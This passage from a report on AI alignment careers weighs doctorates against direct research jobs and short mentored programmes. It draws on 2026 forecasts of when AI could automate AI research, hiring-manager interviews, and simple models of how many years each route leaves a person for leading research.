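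3.6 × 0.65 × 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 2.6 graduates

to the 324 from the first generation. That is less than 1 per cent, and at a lead share of 20 per cent it is about half a lead.

Over 20 years, the same calculation gives about 155 second-generation graduates, compared with 649 from the original professors. The second generation adds almost a quarter to the original professors' output, and its share is still rising. The choice between a chair and a set of fellowships therefore depends on the funder's time horizon. A professor is an expensive way to supply a few graduates over ten years, but over 20 or 30 years the professor's former students account for a substantial part of the return, provided they stay in alignment and find universities willing to appoint them.

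## Whether the doctorate is too slow a route

A student who starts an American doctorate in autumn 2027 will probably graduate in 2032 or 2033, and may need a few more years to become a research lead. By then, AI systems may be doing much of AI research. In that case, the student would be ready to direct alignment research only after the most important decisions have been made.

The objection that a doctorate is too slow holds only if human research leads will lose most of their value before the student becomes one, and if the student could do something more useful in the meantime.

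The objection that a doctorate is too slow applies to some students more than others. A student now in the fourth year could graduate in 2029, while a professor appointed in 2027 would normally have no graduates before 2034. Under the assumptions used for the ten-year totals, 50 established professors would have about ten new leads in post by autumn 2030 and 49 by autumn 2036.

### When AI could take over AI research

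OpenAI's target, rather than its forecast, is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would be able to advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. In September 2026, OpenAI announced, based on its own measurements, that it already had an automated "research intern" able to handle a clearly specified task that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the "automated coder". AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

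The group has since forecast much earlier dates. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They define this as roughly the point where a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Broader surveys give much later dates. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. They gave a 25 per cent chance of its arriving by 2039. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, obtained a median of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

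| Forecast | Made in | What would have to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (target) |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its software engineers | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 (two medians) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best humans without AI | Probably 2027 |
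| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (expert median) |

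The dates differ partly because they describe different things. AI could take over AI research years before it outperforms professionals in every office job, so someone could accept both OpenAI's date and the experts' 2050. The wording of the question also matters. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 2098 for the automation of all occupations, 56 years later than their median for machines that do every task better than humans. But definitions do not explain the whole gap. AI that can automate all white-collar work would nearly meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, and Lifland and colleagues think it could arrive more than 20 years before the experts' median.

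The automation of AI research is the more relevant milestone for someone choosing a career in alignment. The main evidence for an early date is a report by METR, which studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Simple extrapolations of recent trends then put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

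METR's finding surprised the forecasters. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November 2026, and they have not settled why the model was wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check all of METR's reasoning.

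Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is much less capable in real research than these forecasts imply. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, in which the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail, so his finding and METR's could both be correct. Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

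Past errors are a reason to give the surveys less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. If OpenAI's target slipped by the same proportion, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031, still before a student who starts in 2027 graduates.

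The forecasts also change faster than anyone can finish a doctorate. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, forecasters generally moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A student who chose a career based on one year's forecasts could easily have regretted it the next. It is more sensible to treat AGI before 2030 and AGI after 2035 as serious possibilities, and to ask how each career option would turn out in either case.

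### Gleave's case for the doctorate

Adam Gleave, a Berkeley graduate who co-founded FAR AI, argued in 2024 that more people who want to lead safety research should take a doctorate. But he thought someone who wants to become an excellent research contributor would learn faster as an engineer on a good team.

Gleave thought a doctorate combines a free choice of questions with regular feedback, which the alternatives rarely do. A junior employee at an AI company usually works on an agenda that managers have set. Many alignment non-profits also have a fixed agenda, and their staff may be too junior to mentor well. Independent researchers can choose any question, but most have no mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week.

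Gleave accepted that timing could defeat this argument. He estimated that learning to lead research takes around five years, so the effort looks unattractive if transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) is likely within that time. If it is ten years away, the graduate still has about five years to lead research.

That calculation works if AI arrives in ten years, but a forecast of "within ten years" includes earlier dates. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI by 2036 must also allow for it arriving in 2029, when a student who started in 2027 would be in the second year. Even so, research does not have to be useful in every possible future to be worth doing. If a doctorate made a person's research three times as good but halved the time they had to do it, they would still achieve one and a half times as much.

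Other critics doubt that the improvement is so large. Some supervisors reward publication above honesty or clarity, and their students can learn bad habits. Defenders of the doctorate reply that even an ordinary programme teaches students to compare a method with a simple baseline, repeat an experiment with different random seeds and report the uncertainty. Researchers without close mentoring often omit these steps. Both sides think the quality of the supervisor matters, so the case for a doctorate is much stronger with a good safety professor than with whoever makes an offer.

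### Research during the degree

Students do research throughout the doctorate, so those years are not all lost. A student who joins a safety group in 2027 could have done three years of alignment research by autumn 2030, while one who spends the same years on medical imaging will have learned to do research but added little to alignment.

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who left a technical AI safety doctorate in Germany, argues that most academic papers have no effect on what AI companies do. Academics cannot see which safety problems are urgent inside a company, and they often lack access to its newest models. They can show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with more computing power then has to try it on a large one.

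This criticism is weaker for topics that do not require training a frontier model. The same essay mentions interpretability, benchmarks and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and students can do useful work on all three at a university. But if AI research is automated by 2030, results that companies can use immediately will matter more, and a person inside a company is better placed to produce them.

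Doing a doctorate may also add a safety researcher to the field when taking a job would not. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out that a doctoral student may take a place from an applicant with no interest in safety, while a safety organisation that did not hire the student would have hired another safety researcher. This advantage is greatest in an ordinary machine learning group, because a safety professor who turns one student away will probably admit another who also wants to work on alignment.

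### Leaving early

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024 for junior safety researchers, argues that a doctorate does not commit anyone to six years, since students can leave early. It recommends applying even for people unsure whether they want the degree. Applying took a few days to a few weeks of work, and each application cost about $80. Applicants then had most of a year to decide whether to start.

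Leaving has costs, however. It may upset the supervisor and make them less willing to admit other safety students. It can also be emotionally difficult. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by a former student who, for that reason, decided in advance when to reconsider. The student found the work unproductive, was glad to have left, and thinks many more students should do the same.

The option to leave is useful because a student can learn a lot in two years about how fast AI is progressing. By autumn 2029, someone who started in 2027 will know whether a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027 and whether OpenAI met its target. The student can finish if progress has been slow, or join a safety team with two years of research training if it has been fast, although the team may by then hire fewer junior people.

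A person who takes a job first can start a doctorate later, but for a company employee this would mean a large pay cut. Gleave suggested that a year or two as a research contributor can be good preparation, as long as the person publishes, gets a strong reference and does not get used to the salary.

### How many years each route leaves for leading

To see when the delay matters, suppose two people start in autumn 2027, one on a doctorate and the other in a research job. The doctoral student takes 5.5 years to graduate and another two to become a lead. The employee takes five years to become a lead. Assume that 20 per cent of doctoral graduates become alignment leads, as estimated earlier, and that 10 per cent of people who go straight into a job do. The 10 per cent is a guess.

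If human leads stop being useful t years after autumn 2027, then

expected years leading after a doctorate = 0.2 × (t − 7.5)

expected years leading after direct entry = 0.1 × (t − 5)

with a minimum of zero in each case.

| Human leads stop being useful in autumn | Years leading after a doctorate | Years leading after direct entry | Expected years, doctorate | Expected years, direct entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
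| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2035 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2045 | 10.5 | 13 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Neither person becomes a lead by 2030, so they have to choose based on what they could contribute as junior researchers. In the 2035 case, direct entry is better because the employee leads for three years and the graduate for only six months. In the 2045 case, the graduate's higher chance of becoming a lead outweighs the delay. The two routes are equal when t is ten, in autumn 2037.

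That date is sensitive to the assumptions. If graduates became leads as soon as they finished, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell did, the date would be autumn 2033. If a quarter of students left without a degree and never became leads, it would be spring 2040. If direct entry gave people the same chance of becoming leads, the doctorate would never catch up. So how much the doctorate itself adds matters as much as the forecasts.

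Someone unsure about the date should average over the possibilities. If there is a 50 per cent chance of 2030 and a 25 per cent chance each of 2035 and 2045, the doctorate gives 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 2.1 = 0.55 expected years of leading, and direct entry gives 0.40. The doctorate gives more even though 2030 is the most likely date, because neither person would lead by then.

But a year of leading may be worth more when there is little time left. If each year counted five times as much in the 2035 case, direct entry would be slightly ahead, by 0.70 to 0.65. The comparison also leaves out the work people do before they lead. Counting it would favour whichever route lets them do more useful work as juniors.

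There may be no single date when human leads stop being useful. OpenAI's planned automated researcher would still work under human supervision, so people would have to choose its tasks and judge its results. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher compares AI with people working without it, so people working with AI might still do better than AI alone. Alignment may need human judgment for longer than other research, because it is risky to rely on AI to check whether AI is trustworthy. But a few hundred experienced leads might be enough to supervise automated research, and companies may not choose new graduates for that work.

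A deliberate slowdown would also give students more time. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no slowdown, but they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments or companies slowed AI development in this way, they would need people able to use the extra years well. Mowshowitz advises against plans that need more time than a 2027 arrival of AI would allow, but also against plans that fail if AI takes longer. The second warning is a good reason for the field to keep training doctoral students, even if many individuals should take jobs instead.

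### What employers expect to need

Employers' needs may change before new students graduate. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Some organisations with money hired only people who needed very little supervision, because senior supervisors were scarce.

Technical organisations mostly wanted what MATS calls Iterators, people who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda. Iterators are research contributors in the sense used here, and a doctorate is a slow way to become one. But most of these organisations expected Connectors, who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments.

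This supports the doctorate's emphasis on choosing questions, but the timing fits current students better than future ones. Two years after the interviews is late 2027, when a student starting that autumn will have been enrolled for only a few months. Connectors are also rarer than research leads. Asked about the findings, MATS explained that most organisations have one Connector as founder, and everyone else iterates on that person's agenda. Connectors could therefore become much more valuable without many more posts opening up.

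The interviews raise a problem for direct entry too. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They had found that senior engineers use AI tools far better than junior engineers, who often accept badly designed code that senior engineers would notice. If organisations hire fewer juniors, they will have fewer people to promote, and a funded doctoral place may become one of the few positions where someone can spend years learning to make these judgments.

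MATS's findings are a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. One person conducted and analysed all the interviews, and MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. MATS runs training programmes, so it has an interest in what employers say about such programmes. It had not formally checked how accurate the predictions in its 2024 report were. The shortage of supervisors is the most reliable finding because managers were describing their present situation, but what they will want in two years is much less certain.

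### Other ways to train a lead

A doctorate takes far more of a mentor's time than a short programme. A student who finishes in 5.5 years uses about 500 hours of supervision, assuming two hours a week of meetings and reading for 46 weeks a year. A three-month fellow at the same weekly rate uses about 26 hours. The time a professor spends supervising one doctoral graduate would therefore be enough to supervise about 20 fellows.

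| Route | Length | Mentor time per person | Evidence that people go on to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in a safety group | About 5.5 years in the US, 4.5 in Britain | About 500 hours in the US | 4 of 14 graduates of the Berkeley centre |
| Short mentored programme such as MATS | Often three months | About 26 hours at the same weekly rate | 10 per cent of earlier MATS alumni founded a safety organisation |
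| Company fellowship | Usually months | Similar, if the mentor meets the fellow weekly | Too recent for many alumni to have become leads |
| Promotion within a laboratory | No fixed length | Depends on the manager | Individual examples |

Even a small success rate would make short programmes a good use of mentors' time. In the earlier example, ten doctoral graduates added one lead beyond those who would have led anyway. On that assumption, the 500 hours spent supervising one doctoral student add a tenth of a lead. Twenty fellows would match this if one in 200 became a lead because of the programme. Nobody has measured how often that happens. The 10 per cent who founded organisations are not a measure of it, because the programme selected promising people who might have founded them anyway.

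Three months is probably too short for most people to learn to set a research agenda. Organisations told MATS that they often can't tell from a fellowship project of this length whether a researcher is independent or works well only under close supervision. Many fellows who later become leads will need several hundred more hours of mentoring from someone else, perhaps in a doctorate, so the programme often supplements longer training rather than replacing it.

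Company fellowships, such as Anthropic's, have the same limit but offer better access to computing, models and possible employers. A good fellow may find a permanent mentor at the company, and the company benefits from hiring someone its staff have already worked with. The organisations MATS interviewed regarded having worked with a candidate as the best evidence about them. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references but a great deal to those from safety researchers whose judgment they knew. This gives a safety professor's students another advantage over those of an equally good supervisor elsewhere in machine learning.

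People without doctorates can become leads through promotion within a laboratory. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* cites the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, saying that neither has a graduate degree. But two examples do not show how many others started in similar jobs and did not become leads. A laboratory could provide much better evidence by reporting how many of the junior researchers it hired in a given year were leading others five years later, and how many of those had doctorates.
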